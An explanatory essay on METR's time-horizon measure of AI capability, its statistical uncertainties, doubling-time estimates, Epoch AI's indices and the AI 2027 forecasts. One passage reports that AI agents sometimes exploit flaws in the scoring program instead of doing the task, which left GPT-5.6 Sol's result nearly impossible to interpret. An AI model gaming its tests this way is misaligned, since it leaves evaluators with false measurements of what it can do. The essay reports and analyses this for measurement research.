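The best-known trend curve for AI systems starts in 2019 and plots their time horizon, a measure devised by the research nonprofit METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The main alternative is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score.

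### From tasks to a time horizon

The 2025 suite had 170 automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds (one is to identify which of four files is a shell script). Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research tasks are rated at eight hours each.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had no human times, so researchers estimated them. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

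probability of success = 1 / [1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))]

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's horizons for GPT-5 were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The curve through those two points gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

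The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system works on its own. It also describes the human completion times as those of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge of the project.

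### What the error bars leave out

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They computed the interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn by resampling task families, then tasks within each family, then runs. All the models were tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy sample raises every model's horizon together and hardly changes the slope. They therefore trust the doubling time more than any one model's horizon.

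The interval doesn't account for the choice of models, which Kwa and colleagues tested separately when they extrapolated the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's horizons to a work year, instead resamples the models but not the tasks, so its bands are also too narrow.

METR also treats the human times as exact. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its averages. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the one bias that ErnestScribbler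 couldn't test would affect it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks are longer than they seem, and horizons have grown faster than the curve shows.

The choice of whom to time matters even more for the level of the curve. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI systems performed about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the staff's.

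Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and roughly three of those five doublings were in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

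Some of the apparent speed of growth in 2023 and 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then, which was entirely above the flat stretch. The horizon doubled about every three and a half months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours in early 2026. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

### Doubling times from 207 days to 89

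In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to the larger suite of 228 tasks. It didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the long trend combines their old horizons with new ones for later models. The next table includes that trend and the shorter ones, along with the rates that *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* took from METR's results file a few months later.

| Data | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
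|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Old and new suites joined | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Larger suite, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Larger suite, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's results file, spring 2026 | Since 2019 | About 188 days | 3.8-fold |
| METR's results file, spring 2026 | Since 2023 | About 129 days | 7.1-fold |

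The recent rates are far outside the interval of 166 to 240 days because that interval is for the average rate since 2019. The recent rates are also based on few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025, which used seven models.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans can change the measured growth rate. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were annotators' estimates, which seem to be too low for the easiest problems. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

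Forecasts usually extend the curve to one month of work, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues put this in mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years, and noted that most of their uncertainty was about things the interval leaves out. (Their introduction ends the range in mid-2031 and their conclusion in mid-2030.) A later starting point brings in a second source of error. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Starting from its release in February 2026, the one-month horizon arrives on these dates:

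| Doubling time | Starting at 5.3 hours | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

Uncertainty about this one model changes the forecast date by almost sixteen months at a doubling time of 131 days, compared with fifteen months for the choice of trend at the central estimate of 12 hours. A long trend line fitted to many models would depend less on one starting value, but forecasters who believe that progress has sped up usually start from the latest model.

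### Running out of long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved most of the long tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times humans need for long tasks are more often guesses than those for short tasks. By early 2026, METR (2026) considered even the larger suite nearly saturated.

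In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to only about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR estimated the horizon of the next record holder, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

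Cheating made the next result, for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost impossible to interpret. AI agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and decide how to score them. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or twenty months of progress at 131 days per doubling. A bootstrap over tasks and runs would not capture this uncertainty, because the scoring rule is fixed before the resampling starts.

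METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra has reached a time horizon of about a work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Faisal also writes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. If so, the share of tasks with estimated times has risen from 12% in the 2025 paper to 29% in the 228-task suite and now to more than half, and the vertical axis depends more on expert opinion as the models improve.

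A 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 would support the trend since 2023. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 207 days gives 24 hours by September, 131 days gives 37, and 89 days gives 62. But the tasks changed between the two dates, and the 12-hour estimate is so uncertain that 40 hours would be consistent with all three doubling times. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40.

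### Horizons on real research work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. On the judgment tasks in the November update, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer to designing a useful one than those of a year earlier.

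In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's curve with records of what AI agents do inside AI companies. By his estimate, agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. He concludes that the chart greatly overstates agents' real ability and that the gap is widening.

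Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. Employees who know the code work several times faster than METR's contractors. Dividing by METR's own factor of 5 to 18 for this difference still leaves a large gap, roughly two- to eightfold. Hong (2026) also reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its own work tasks.

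Whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of success curve to these figures, with each group at its midpoint, gives rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
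|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. At 80%, it barely changed, because the agents improved most on long tasks and the success curve became flatter. Naam's claim of very slow growth is therefore about reliability. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they extend a curve through two points to tasks much shorter than those in either group. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports OpenAI's caution that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

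### Epoch AI's estimates of compute and capability

Epoch AI has a long series on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the developer doesn't disclose it, Epoch AI infers it from the size of the model and its training data,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

or from the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of peak, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider may have to guess several of these inputs.

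Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as confident, likely or speculative, meaning accurate to within roughly a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year, much faster than the price of computing has fallen, because developers also spend more. At that pace, a factor of 30 is more than two years of growth. The long-run trend is clear despite such errors, but they could hide a change in the last year or two, and estimates are sparse for the closed models of 2026.

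According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated inside Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to AI doing research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Naam cites two economists who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't determine the cause from public estimates, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

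The Epoch Capabilities Index measures test results instead of inputs. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This lets Epoch AI compare models that have no tests in common. But the scale has no natural unit, and stretching its upper end would make progress look faster without changing the order of the models.

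In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores and found a break in April 2024. After the break, the index rose by about 15 points a year instead of 8, or about 90% faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier data and compared how well they predicted results six months ahead. It used four measures of capability and prepared the data for each in four ways.

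The capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines did best across these measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

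The evidence for an acceleration is good, since the result held for all four ways of preparing the data. The form of the acceleration is much less clear. Several other curves forecast nearly as well as the best one, a pair of lines, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a growth rate. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 could have known to fit reasoning models separately. All three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

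The index and the horizons agree well. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, eight points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. These are close to METR's long-run and recent rates, respectively. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two measures cover many of the same models and similar skills.

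AI companies also calculate their own versions of the index, with different results. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives METR's overall estimate for Anthropic as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's series includes unreleased models, and thezvi points out that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Naam thinks that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, so Anthropic's rate could have doubled without the frontier's rate doubling.

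### AI 2027 and infinite horizons

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, has AI surpassing humans at nearly everything within a few years. One of the models behind its dates extended METR's horizon until AI could replace the best programmers. In some of the simulated futures the doubling time stayed constant, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, infinitely many take

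T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Such a curve has a singularity date, like the hyperbolas fitted to milestones, but this date doesn't depend on the data point the curve starts from.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this a central objection in a long critique in June 2025. If the horizon is 15 minutes today, with the shrinking doubling times above it reaches one month of work after 25 months. If it were 15 milliseconds, 60,000 times shorter, the same curve would reach one month after 37 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, the shorter starting horizon would instead add more than five years. The accelerating forecast therefore depends more on the model's assumptions than on its main measurement. titotal also objected that the accelerating curves fitted METR's earlier data poorly.

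The forecast allows an infinite horizon because an AI system that can do whatever a person can, for as long as a person can, has no longest task. Its horizon is therefore infinite, although its abilities are not. Kwa and colleagues also accept this. It makes it possible for the horizon to become infinite by a finite date, but it doesn't justify the figure of 10% or show that acceleration has begun. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola.

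Lifland replied in detail, accepted some of the errors and corrected the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth as a serious possibility. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that forecast full automation of coding about three years later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They cited METR's newer results and revised their assumed current doubling time to 4 to 4.5 months.

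Early attempts to score the original curve were hasty. In August 2025, a commenter under tdo's post read the curve's accelerating line as reaching 4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter called strong evidence against the forecasting model. No system reached 4 hours in 2025, but by Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview did in early 2026, only a few months late.

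The measurements so far can't distinguish between the two kinds of growth. In the next table, both curves start at o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and take four months to double for the first time.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 10 hours | 12 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| September 2026 | 35 hours | 70 hours | About a work week |
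| April 2027 | 117 hours | 760 hours | |
| August 2028 | 1,900 hours | Infinite | |

The September figure favours the constant doubling time, but the curves differ by only a factor of two at that point, and errors in the human task times alone could cause a larger difference. By April 2027 the curves will differ by a factor of more than six. To tell them apart, METR will need tasks that take people several months and reliable estimates of how long those tasks take.
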